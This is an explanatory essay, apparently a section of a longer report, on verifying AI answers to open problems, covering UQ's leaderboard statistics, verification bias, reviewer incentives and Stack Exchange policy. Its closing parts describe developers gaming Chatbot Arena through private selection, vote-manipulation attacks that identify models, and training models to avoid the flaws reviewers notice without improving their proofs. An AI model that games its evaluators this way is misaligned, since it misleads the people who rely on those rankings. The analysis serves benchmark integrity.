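The difference in cost is smaller than it looks, because the Prove2Me figures are flat monthly subscriptions, while the swarm paid for each use of a model. The missions also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better models from that of the platform's design. All the missions in the table formalized published mathematics, so they don't show how well the platform would handle AI answers to open problems, where nobody has a trusted proof to work from.

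### Correctness and understanding

Trombetti welcomes Lean and Palomar but argues that a formally correct proof may not yet be mathematics that people can understand, teach or reuse. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true and which assumption is essential. Sometimes the most valuable part of a paper is an intermediate argument that someone later applies to a different problem. He thinks a person who turns fifty pages of AI output into five clear ones has made an intellectual contribution. He also worries about how students will learn if new proofs exist mainly as enormous formal files.

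Cutts reports that, a year before Alpöge's result, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, because a proof is supposed to produce understanding. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Avigad and colleagues make a more practical objection, that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They describe a sphere-packing project that a company finished with AI. The project's team found it easier to throw away the AI's code and write its own, still with help from AI, than to clean up the existing code.

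The reply is that Lean frees reviewers to do what Trombetti wants, because a specialist who doesn't have to spend a week looking for a gap can spend it finding the main idea or searching for earlier work. Formalization itself can also teach people something. Lee says he and his colleagues found a more direct argument for one technical part of a sphere-packing proof while formalizing it. He adds that an author can change a number in a formal theorem and see at once where the proof breaks.

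But people made those discoveries because they were working through the proofs. When agents formalize a paper overnight, nobody has to understand it, and the week a reviewer saves is useful only if somebody spends it on the explanation. One group has tried to encourage this. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, students at Caltech had planned a contest to solve open problems with AI. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the organisers changed the aim to finding new proofs of old results and began collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand.

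### Subjects without a checker

Lean can check theoretical computer science as well as mathematics, and it also has libraries for physics and economics. In those two subjects it can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit the world. For UQ's question about a planet near a black hole, Lean could check the derivation of a temperature formula, but a physicist would have to decide whether the formula left out an important source of heat.

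Even someone asking a purely mathematical question may want more than a true statement. In UQ's most upvoted question, the asker wants to prove a fact about rings without using prime ideals. Lean would accept the usual proof, which uses them, so a reviewer would have to check the method.

Biology, medicine, history and literature have nothing equivalent to Lean. Nesterov notes that truth in the natural sciences depends on believing that somebody did an experiment correctly, and so ultimately on agreement among scientists. Programmers can run code against tests, though a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case. Somebody has to find and read the source to identify a pamphlet's printer or a half-remembered novel.

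## Scoring models when most answers are unreviewed

By 22 September 2025, reviewers had judged 106 of UQ's first 4,000 answers, all from the 193 that had passed the validator. UQ ranks models by their number of verified answers, so a model can rank low because its answers are wrong or because nobody has reviewed them.

### UQ's leaderboard

On 23 June 2026 UQ listed nine models, which had solved ten questions between them.

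| Rank | Model | Answers that passed the validator | Verified count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3-pro | 75 | 4 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | o4-mini | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | o3 | 44 | 1 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 1 |
| 6 | GPT-5 | 88 | 0 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | K2-Think | 0 | 0 |

The verified counts add up to 11 because two models got credit for the same question. They match the counts the UQ team published in September 2025, so nothing at the top had changed in nine months. On 7 August 2026, UQ still listed no solved technology questions for o3-pro.

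GPT-5 has 88 answers that passed UQ's validator, more than any other model, but it ranks sixth, behind a model with 11. On 8 May 2026, UQ listed no solved questions for GPT-5. Reviewers may have rejected all 88 answers or never looked at them. The UQ team's published review counts don't show which, because they don't cover GPT-5, which wasn't among the eight models the team first tested.

A rough calculation suggests that reviewers had checked few of GPT-5's 88 passing answers. They accepted 4 of the 46 o3-pro answers they checked. If GPT-5's passing answers were equally likely to be right and reviewers had checked all 88, the chance of finding none right would be about 1 in 3,000. Even 30 reviews would probably have found at least one. Alternatively, GPT-5 may be unusually good at writing wrong answers that pass.

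### What the verified count measures

A model answers N questions and gets a share p of them right. The validator passes a share r of the right answers, which is its recall. Reviewers then give a verdict on a share v of the right answers that passed. If they never make a mistake,

expected verified count = N × p × r × v

Only p measures the model's ability. Suppose an older model answers 4% of 500 questions correctly and a newer one answers 12%. With a recall of 35%, the validator passes 7 of the older model's correct answers and 21 of the newer one's. If reviewers have covered 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the expected counts are 4.2 and 2.1. The newer model gets half the older one's score even though it answers three times as many questions correctly.

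The formula assumes that each model submits one answer per question and that reviewers read only answers that pass. Comparing two models by their counts also requires r and v to be the same for both. A validator that favours its own developer's models gives them a higher r, and models that have been on the site longer usually have a higher v. A platform also can't observe v directly, because v is the coverage of *right* answers and the platform can only observe its coverage of all the answers that passed. The two are equal if reviewers are as likely to finish reviewing a right answer as a wrong one.

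Reviewers do make mistakes, as the flaw in DeepSeek-R1's one verified answer shows. Suppose they accept a share a of the right answers they check and a share b of the wrong ones. If f is the validator's false-pass rate, and reviewers cover right and wrong answers equally, the formula becomes

expected verified count = N × v × (p × r × a + (1 − p) × f × b)

The second term can be large because most answers are wrong. If a model answers 2% of 500 questions correctly, and the pipeline has the rates o3's had on Humanity's Last Exam (r about 34%, f about 11%), about 3 right answers and 54 wrong ones would pass. With full coverage, reviewers who accept 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would accept about 3 of each, so nearly half of the verified count would be false.

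First Proof avoids r and v because its organisers have referees judge every submission. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Nature*) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on the second batch. The other four were failures, not unreviewed answers. Reviewing every submission keeps the test very small, so one more solution raises the score by ten percentage points.

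### How many of o3-pro's answers are right

Of o3-pro's 75 passing answers, reviewers accepted 4 and rejected 42, leaving 29 without a verdict. If the verdicts are correct, between 4 and 33 of the 75 are right. The same calculation gives a range for each model in the September count that had any passing answers. The last column estimates how many answers would be right if reviewers had picked answers at random, by multiplying the share of reviewed answers they accepted by the number that passed.

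| Model | Passed | Reviewed | Accepted | Possible number right | Estimate if review were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 | 4 to 33 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 | 3 to 18 | 7.5 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 | 2 to 13 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 | 1 to 20 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

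The ranges determine the order of only one pair of models. At least 4 of o3-pro's passing answers are right, while at most 3 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's are. Every other pair could be tied or in the reverse order.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes o3-pro on the random-review estimates. Reviewers had covered 61% of o3-pro's passing answers and only 40% of Gemini's, and they accepted a larger share of Gemini's. But Gemini's lead is based on three accepted answers out of ten reviewed. The 95% ranges, which allow for chance in which answers reviewers picked, are 3 to 14 for Gemini and 4 to 12 for o3-pro.

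Even those ranges are too optimistic, because the reviewed answers aren't a random sample. As the UQ team acknowledges, reviewers reach verdicts on wrong answers sooner. So the 29 o3-pro answers without a verdict probably include a larger share of right answers than the 46 with one.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the bias, which nobody has measured. If reviewers were twice as likely to settle a wrong answer as a right one, the observed verdicts would imply that 12 of the 75 answers were right, with reviewers having settled 4 of those 12 and 42 of the 63 wrong ones. If they were five times as likely, about 24 would be right. So a plausible bias can double or even quadruple the estimate, and collecting more reviews in the same way wouldn't reveal the bias.

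The validator also rejected 425 of o3-pro's answers. If nothing is known about those answers, o3-pro could have answered anywhere from 4 to 458 of the 500 questions correctly. The upper figure is implausible, and a small check of four models by the UQ team gives some evidence against it. The validator rejected 97 of the 100 answers in that check, and all 97 were wrong. If those 97 were a random sample of rejected answers, at most about 3% of rejected answers would be right, or 13 of o3-pro's 425. However, the 97 answers cover only 25 questions, none came from o3-pro, and models often fail on the same questions.

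### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, which settles whether they have the disease. Few patients with a normal scan have one, so researchers know little about the cases the scan missed. The resulting error, called verification bias, is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

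Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented group of 500 patients. In the example, the scan corresponds to the validator and the biopsy to expert review.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
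| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, 55 had the disease, and the scan had flagged 50 of them. The scan's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, therefore appears to be 91%.

The correction applies each group's biopsy results to everyone in that group. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, which suggests about 67 cases among the 100. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which suggests 50 cases among the 400. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

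The method needs some reviews of rejected cases, and it becomes unstable when those reviews find very few mistakes. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cases of disease instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers point out that one patient in 500 shouldn't make so much difference. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

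UQ's data have this weakness. The random-review estimate for o3-pro is 6.5 right answers among those that passed, and the small check of 97 rejected answers found no right ones, so the corrected recall is 100%. If one of those 97 had been right, the same calculation would give about 4 right answers among o3-pro's 425 rejected answers and a recall of 60%.

Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth were verified. The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average but varied enormously between studies. An individual study was about as precise as one with 98% fewer patients and complete results. Likewise, model scores based on thousands of mostly unreviewed answers may be no more precise than scores based on a hundred answers that were all checked by experts.

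The correction also assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the decision to verify does not depend on the true condition. On UQ, reviewing seems to depend at least on the subject. In June 2026, UQ listed at least five of Gemini's answers to questions from the Mathematics site as still awaiting review, along with answers on chemistry, finance and quantum computing. Reviewers had rejected at least three of its answers to questions from MathOverflow and two from Theoretical Computer Science.

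Applying the correction separately to each subject, or to each group that the screening creates, can solve part of this problem. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to patients who have had three screening tests, and UQ's validator similarly makes three checks. An answer that failed only the last check is more promising than one that failed the first. But grouping doesn't help if reviewers abandon the right answers within a group because those answers take too long to confirm.

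Medical researchers describe another bias, which arises when different patients get different reference tests. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, it can push the results in either direction. On a verification platform, the original asker may judge one answer, a specialist may judge another, and Lean may check a third. If lenient askers judge most of one model's answers and strict specialists judge most of another's, the two models' counts won't be comparable even if every answer is reviewed.

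### Audits, weights and published coverage

The most reliable way to remove the bias towards answers that are easy to refute is to audit a random sample and require reviewers to reach a verdict on each answer. This works only if reviewers finish the hard ones. If they can't settle an answer, the platform should report it as unsettled and widen the range around the model's score, rather than replace the answer with an easier one.

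Auditing the answers that passed the validator is practical. Reviewing o3-pro's other 29 answers would reduce the range of 4 to 33 to a single number. For GPT-5, the platform could review a random sample of 30 of the 88. If 3 were right, the estimate would be about 9 correct answers, with a 95% range from 3 to about 20. That range is wide, but it is far more informative than a zero that may not reflect the model's performance.

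Auditing rejected answers takes much more work because so few of them are right. If reviewers checked 50 of o3-pro's 425 rejected answers and found none right, as many as 23 of the 425 could still be right at the usual 95% confidence level. If they checked 150 and found none right, the limit would still be about 7, and reading that many wrong answers is a poor use of experts' time.

A platform can reduce the work by sampling promising answers more heavily and weighting the results. Each right answer that reviewers find counts as 1/q right answers, where q is the chance that the platform would select it for review. Suppose that 25 of the 425 answers failed only the validator's final check. Reviewers read all 25 and one in ten of the other 400. They find 3 right answers in the first group and 1 in the second, so the estimate is 3 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 13. Because the answer from the second group counts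 as ten, the estimate would fall from 13 to 3 if reviewers had wrongly marked it right.

The weights are reliable when the platform draws the sample, because it then knows q. When reviewers choose for themselves, the platform has to estimate q from recorded data such as subject, answer length and number of votes. It can't correct for factors it hasn't recorded. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of answers that nobody would ever choose, because their q is zero.

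Platforms can report how many answers have been reviewed without using statistical methods. UQ shows o3-pro's score as "4 / 500" with an asterisk, which most readers would take to mean 4 right answers out of 500. A fuller entry would be "4 accepted, 42 rejected, 29 waiting, 425 screened out; 22 September 2025". The date would let readers tell whether a low score reflects a year of reviewing or a week. UQ's lists of passing answers give the date of each answer but not the date of its verdict.

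### How long a question stays open

A platform that runs for years can also measure how long questions take to solve. This is a natural measure of progress, since questions should be solved faster as models improve, but it depends heavily on which events mark the start and end of the measured time.

The time taken to solve a question could be measured from when somebody first asked it, when the platform added it or when a particular model first attempted it. The measurement could end when a model wrote a correct answer or when a reviewer accepted it. These dates can be far apart. At least ten Gemini answers dated 1 August 2025 were still waiting for review 326 days later. If a reviewer accepts one of them in 2027, the model will have solved the question in 2025, but using the acceptance date will place the solution in 2027.

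UQ's public list supports only rough estimates of how long questions took to solve. On 16 May 2026, it gave each question's posting date and status, but not the date it was solved. One question, about which functions can be built from exponentiation and rounding down, was posted on 24 December 2022 and marked solved. A reader can tell only that it was solved within about three years and five months.

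For unsolved questions, only a minimum time to solution is known. By June 2026, the most upvoted one had been open for just over 13 years, so its time to solution is at least that long. Statisticians call such a time censored. Leaving censored questions out would make progress look much too fast, because the average would include only the questions solved quickly enough to count.

The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier method, which asks at each solution what share of the questions still under observation stayed open. Suppose a platform starts with ten questions:

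- A model solves one after 2 months. Nine of ten stay open, or 90%.
- The operators withdraw two badly worded questions after 3 months, leaving seven.
- A model solves another after 6 months. Six of seven stay open, and 90% × 6/7 is 77%.
- Three of the remaining questions joined the site only 7 months ago, so their records end there.
- A model solves another after 10 months. Two of three stay open, and 77% × 2/3 is 51%.

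An estimated 49% of such questions are solved within ten months. Dividing the three solutions by the ten questions would give 30%, but that wrongly assumes all ten were tracked for the full period.

This works only if questions stop being tracked for reasons unrelated to how soon they would have been solved. If operators withdraw the questions that seem hopeless, the remaining ones will make models look faster than they are. Questions that people solve first also need separate treatment. After the UQ team found the Jeff Hawke comic online, a model could still identify it but would no longer be the first.

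### Retired models and failed attempts

Developers replace models every few months, often before reviewers have finished with the old ones. A retired model can still gain verified answers as reviewers work through its backlog, but it can't attempt questions added after it was withdrawn, and counting those as failures would be unfair. Platforms also need to record each answer under the model version that produced it. Otherwise, a developer's latest model may get credit for questions that an earlier version solved.

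Epoch AI keeps this kind of record for FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level problems with known answers. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, but that GPT-5 had already solved one and GPT-5.1 the other. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved another problem, the problem's author suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. On a verification platform, the harder version would need its own entry and starting date, since nobody had tried it.

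Because p is a share, calculating it requires counting failed attempts as well as successes. The UQ team gave its first eight models one attempt per question, but it doesn't require outside developers to report how many attempts they made. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each independent try has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If its developer can recognise the right answer and posts only that one, the model looks far more reliable than it is.

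Even the denominator of a pass rate can be unclear. UQ reports K2-Think's pass rate out of 498 questions instead of 500 and does not explain the missing two. OpenAI tried roughly 4,000 problems for its October 2026 release, and the number it solved is hard to interpret without that figure.

Readers can also use a record of failures to interpret a question that stays open. If thirty models have been tested on a question over the past year and reviewers have checked their answers and found none correct, the question is probably hard for current models. But if no model has been tested on it since August 2025, another year without a solution is no evidence about the models released in that year.

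## Rewards for reviewers, manipulation and moderation

By September 2025, 87 of the 193 UQ answers that had passed the validator still had no verdict. The main obstacle is that answers cost much less to produce than to check. GPT-6 Astra attempted First Proof's ten problems for $36, or $3.60 each. At $100 an hour, $3.60 pays for about two minutes of an expert's time, but checking a long proof can take days.

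Most of the benefit of a review goes to other people. When a reviewer confirms an answer, the asker gets a solution, the developer gets a point and later readers don't have to check it themselves. The reviewer could have got the same solution without doing this work by waiting for someone else to check it.

Volunteer moderators on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, banned ChatGPT's answers within days of its release in 2022. They said that many of the answers were wrong but typically looked as if they might be good, and that anyone could produce them easily.

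### What makes people review

The person who asked a question has the most obvious reason to check an answer to it. But each question has only one asker, who may have lost interest after years without an answer. UQ's team had help from 24 askers. If each had checked one question, they would have covered a sixth of the 144 questions that had a passing answer.

For everyone else, Nie and colleagues suggest public credit, perhaps with badges for active reviewers, and the educational value of criticising AI answers as incentives. UQ's first year gives little sign that these are enough, since the verified counts did not change for nine months.

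Stack Exchange has a stronger form of credit. Its users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and the points unlock privileges. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ChatGPT ban, suggests that people contribute partly to show what they know. In an experiment with 440 participants, contributors did more to signal their own knowledge when a site restricted AI content. The ban may also have reduced participation, since users posted fewer questions and answers after it and fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time.

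Reviewing gives people less opportunity to show their knowledge. A reviewer who finds a subtle flaw looks clever, but one who spends a week confirming a proof can only report that it is correct. Public credit may therefore add to the bias towards rejection. Points also attract people who want only the points. Stack Exchange users complain about "robo-reviewers", who approve posts without reading them, and one user cited this problem when asking the company not to award reputation for checking AI answers.

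Learning is a more promising motive for students than for experts. A class could check AI answers for false citations and gaps in logic, and its best work could become reviews. Many experts on Stack Exchange answer questions because they like to teach, but they may not feel the same way about correcting a machine. One user said he enjoyed teaching and so didn't mind checking answers written by people, but had "zero desire to do unpaid validation work" on AI output.

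Paying reviewers would address the complaint about unpaid work, though the sums have to be realistic. In September 2024 Stack Exchange's owner offered each moderator $20 to learn about a planned AI feature and comment on it, according to a moderator quoted in *Timeline for What is "Answer Bot" and what is it doing?* (2024). At $100 an hour, $20 covers 12 minutes of work. A fixed fee per verdict also rewards fast work, so a platform that pays needs some way to recognise careful work.

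### Stack Exchange's rules on AI answers

UQ's questions come from Stack Exchange, where each site decides whether users can post a verified AI answer to the original question. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) bans all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword a human-written answer.

MathOverflow objects to AI-generated answers for a reason unrelated to accuracy. People who ask there want feedback from an expert, and they probably have access to the same AI tools as everyone else. The site is more tolerant of AI for editing and translation. Server Fault, a site for people who run computer systems, objects to AI content that isn't properly referenced. Stack Exchange's *Testing an AI generated content policy banner on Stack Overflow* describes two reminders that sites in the network can choose between, one that the site doesn't allow AI-generated answers and one that people must cite the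 AI.

Enforcing these rules caused a bigger dispute than writing them. In 2023 moderators went on strike after the company told them, across the network, that they could no longer act on a post merely because it seemed to come from an AI. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a user's summary of the change, AI-generated posts were allowed if they met a site's other standards.

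Part of the argument was about how many AI answers there were. When someone estimated 70 to 100 a week, the user kaya3 replied that even this number would do harm. If the answers were left alone, roughly 3,600 to 5,200 would accumulate each year and collect votes from people who couldn't tell that they were wrong. It was also hard to prove that moderators had identified AI posts correctly. *Moderator run AI detection accuracy experiment results* describes how one moderator searched by hand through users' replies to official messages for cases that left no doubt.

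### The Answer Assistant experiment

The company then tried to add community-checked AI answers to the network, using a design described in Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant*. An AI model answered questions that met the site's criteria. At first, only moderators and users with enough reputation could see, edit and vote on each answer. If enough of them verified it and its score was positive, it became public under the name "Answer Bot". The company hoped to reduce the number of unanswered questions and turn passive visitors into editors.

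In December 2024, before the company had announced the experiment, a user noticed the Answer Bot account on Web Applications, a site about online software, where the company had meant to show it only to moderators. Later that month, the test moved to the Raspberry Pi, User Experience, and Arts and Crafts sites. DevClass's *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that users needed only 50 reputation points to take part, and that the response on the network's discussion site was largely negative.

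Many objections were about who would do the checking. Critics argued that anyone able to verify an answer could write a better one, and that the people willing to verify AI answers would be those unable to spot the errors. Others pointed out that the drafts lacked sources, although the company had called attribution "non-negotiable". Some were angry that the company had discussed the plan only with moderators.

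One participant in the preliminary trial defended the idea, saying that the AI gave reasonable answers more than half the time and that reviewing an answer generally takes less time than writing one. But a Web Applications moderator who assessed the drafts for the company found them long and repetitive, and said that checking them took substantial effort even in familiar subjects and more in unfamiliar ones. Both could be right, because finding a single invented detail in a long answer takes longer than checking a short, correct one.

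In February 2025 a company representative replied that the experiment would very likely end without becoming a permanent feature unless it was massively overhauled. Stack Overflow later changed its description of the project to the past tense but published no results there, so readers can't tell how many answers the reviewers approved or how many of those were right.

The Answer Assistant experiment was a fair test of whether people would volunteer for this work, but it hid each answer until reviewers approved it. A reviewer who spent an hour finding a fatal error therefore helped only the small group that could see the draft. UQ, by contrast, keeps rejected answers and their reviews public.

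The company's next product, AI Assist, relied less on volunteers. It launched on Stack Overflow in December 2025, and it finds relevant user posts and credits their authors. Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* describes an AI agent that acts as an "answer auditor". One commenter on the launch announcement asked why human experts should keep answering questions on the site.

### Rewarding care when nobody knows the answer

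A platform can't simply pay reviewers for being right about an open problem, because it doesn't know who is right, but it can mix in some answers that it already knows to be correct or incorrect. Suppose each answer a reviewer receives has a one in five chance of being a proof in which the platform has planted an error. Someone who accepts everything unread has only an 11% chance of reviewing ten answers without accepting a planted error. The platform also has to include some proofs it knows are correct, or people could pass the test by rejecting everything.

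Planted answers use up scarce expert time. If they made up a fifth of the reading, clearing UQ's 87 waiting answers would mean reading another 22 that the platform already knew to be right or wrong. Planted answers also have to look like the real ones, and a specialist will recognise a famous theorem. Someone who catches a planted mistake in a standard argument may still miss an unexpected one in a new argument.

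Paying reviewers for finding errors is simpler than paying them for accepting answers, because other experts usually agree that a step is false once somebody points it out. But a reviewer who spends a week checking a correct proof earns nothing, so sensible reviewers will choose answers that look wrong. One remedy is to pay for acceptances as well, but hold the money for a year and give it to anyone who finds an error in that time. The first reviewer then has a reason to be careful, and other reviewers have a reason to check accepted answers.

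Reviewers can also be paid without checking their verdicts against known answers. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays a reviewer according to how well their verdict predicts another reviewer's.

Paying reviewers only for agreeing with each other would fail. The reviewers in the earlier example accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If only 10% of answers are right, a reviewer who finds an answer convincing should still expect a second reviewer to reject it 57% of the time. A reviewer paid only for agreement would therefore do better by reporting a rejection.

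Peer prediction takes account of how rare acceptances are. From the first verdict, the platform calculates the chance that the second reviewer will accept the answer, which is 43% after an acceptance and 21% after a rejection. It then pays the first reviewer

$100 × (1 − d²)

where d is the difference between that chance and what the second reviewer does, with an acceptance counted as 1 and a rejection as 0.

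| First reviewer's verdict | Payment if the second accepts | Payment if the second rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $68 | $81 |
| Reject | $38 | $96 |

A reviewer who finds the answer convincing can expect $75 for accepting it and $70 for rejecting it. One who finds an error can expect $83 for rejecting it and $78 for accepting it. Reviewing honestly pays about $5 more in both cases, provided the second reviewer is honest too.

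Reviewers can earn more by coordinating than by doing the work. If both reject everything without reading it, each gets $96 every time, while honest reviewers average only $81. A reviewer who always rejects while the other works honestly averages about $80, just $1.35 less than they would earn by spending hours reading.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a partial remedy in 2013. Their method rewards two reviewers for agreeing about the same answer but subtracts a penalty based on how often their verdicts match on different answers. Reviewers who reject everything always match in both cases, so they earn nothing. The honest reviewers in the example agree 69% of the time about the same answer and 61% of the time across different ones, so they earn something. But reviewers could still coordinate on a feature that is quick to check, such as whether the references exist, or all copy the verdict of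 the same AI model.

In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (*A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, 2004), each reviewer gives a verdict and estimates what share of the others will give each verdict. A verdict scores well if it is more common than reviewers predicted. If everyone expects 15% of reviewers to accept an answer and 30% do, each acceptance scores log₂(30/15) = 1 and each rejection scores log₂(70/85) = −0.28. A separate score rewards accurate estimates.

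The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A reviewer who finds a proof convincing expects more acceptances than one who doesn't, so the reviewer's honest opinion is the one most likely to turn out more common than the group predicted. If everyone agrees to reject and predicts that everyone will, each verdict scores log₂(1) = 0. Prelec's proof assumes a very large group, though, which a platform can't gather if it struggles to find even one reviewer for an answer.

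These methods could be useful for short answers that many people can judge. For a long proof in a specialised field, it is more practical to delay payment until others have had time to look for errors, since this needs only one careful reader at a time.

### Manipulating a leaderboard

Once developers care about a ranking, some people will have a reason to submit dishonest verdicts. The best evidence on how this might work comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a site where visitors vote for the answer they prefer before seeing the models' names.

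*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, shows that attackers can manipulate votes even when the models' names are hidden. An attacker works out which model wrote an answer, then votes for or against that model. The researchers collected 50 responses per prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple program to recognise a model from the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

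They then added hostile votes to a simulation built from Arena's past voting data.

| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the target model rarely comes up. Models with many existing votes were harder to move in the ranking. Among the top five, moving a model one place took from 163 to 3,125 votes.

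If a site had no defences, an attacker's main expense would be about $440 to train the recognition program. The researchers calculate the total cost of an attack as the number of accounts times the price of each, plus the number of actions times the cost of each, plus that training. A site can defend itself by limiting what one account can do, making accounts harder to get, or making each action more expensive. The researchers estimate that if Arena gave no weight to repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20. Moving a model from second to first would then cost about $99,000.

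Looking for suspicious voting patterns works less well, because an attacker who votes in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent looks like an ordinary visitor. The site could publish a slightly scrambled ranking to catch people who copy it, but that would make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Arena told the researchers that it wasn't aware of any real attempt at manipulation. It already had protection against bots and was adding logins and further checks.

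Developers can also improve their leaderboard position without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and then choose which to release. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer.

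Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With errors that large, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

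The gain is larger when the versions differ, but its size is uncertain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In their test on Arena, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

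Arena disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%. Arena also said that the numbers behind the 100-point claim were unrelated to its site.

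Arena's main defence was that it published a score only for the model that a developer released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because developers could still choose which of dozens of versions to release. If Arena scores the released model only on new votes, the score no longer benefits from luck in private testing, but the developer still benefits from having found the version that Arena's visitors like best.

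Llama 4 showed how far that version can be from the one people use. In April 2025 Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was a model customised to optimise for human preference. According to the statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena released more than 2,000 comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version and tightened its policies. The Decoder reported that Arena was also considering a fairer way to choose which models visitors see. These changes address unequal treatment of developers, but visitors still vote for the answer they like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, not how well a model handles long and consequential work.

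### What carries over from votes to reviews

An attacker on UQ wouldn't need to identify the model, because its name appears beside the answer. The numbers are also much smaller, so in June 2026 five false acceptances would have taken GPT-5 from zero to first place.

Faking an accepted answer on UQ would be much harder than faking a vote on Arena. A vote expresses a preference, which nobody can prove wrong, while a review makes a claim about a particular answer that anyone can check later, and the verdict can then be reversed. UQ's operators also have to accept the verdict. The danger of manipulation is greatest in subjects where few people can tell a good review from a bad one, because nobody else may check it for years.

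Reviewers who work for a developer are a more likely problem than large numbers of fake accounts. They may know the subject well and believe what they write, but still accept an answer with a repairable gap from their employer's model and reject a rival's answer for the same fault. They can also review their own company's most promising answers first. Even if every verdict were correct, the ranking would then favour that company because more of its answers would have been reviewed.

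Selective submission is almost the same problem on a verification platform as on Arena, since a developer can post only its best answers. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. A verification platform could ask for the same record of attempts, but it can't detect attempts that a developer makes on its own computers and never reports.

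Publishing every attempt could also overload reviewers. If a developer submitted answers to all of UQ's questions from ten versions of a model, it would add 5,000 answers. At UQ's pass rate of about 5%, some 240 would reach reviewers, more than twice as many as they had judged by September 2025. A platform could keep all 5,000 answers on record and ask people to review only a few from each developer.

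AI-written reviews are useful if readers know that AI wrote them. One posted under a person's name is worse than no review, because it makes an answer look checked when no one has read it. Stack Exchange's experience suggests that moderators will find it hard to prove that AI wrote such a post. A platform could ask reviewers to identify the hardest step and explain in their own words why it works, though current models can also produce a plausible explanation. A short conversation with another specialist would be a better test, but it takes more expert time.

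Reviewers' comments are also unusually good training data because they show where an answer failed. Nie and colleagues expect to use feedback to improve their validators, which would save reviewers work. A developer could use the same comments to train a model that avoids the mistakes reviewers notice most. If reviewers often reject answers for false citations, the next model may learn to cite real papers without getting better at proofs. Training on Arena's data similarly helped mainly on questions like Arena's.

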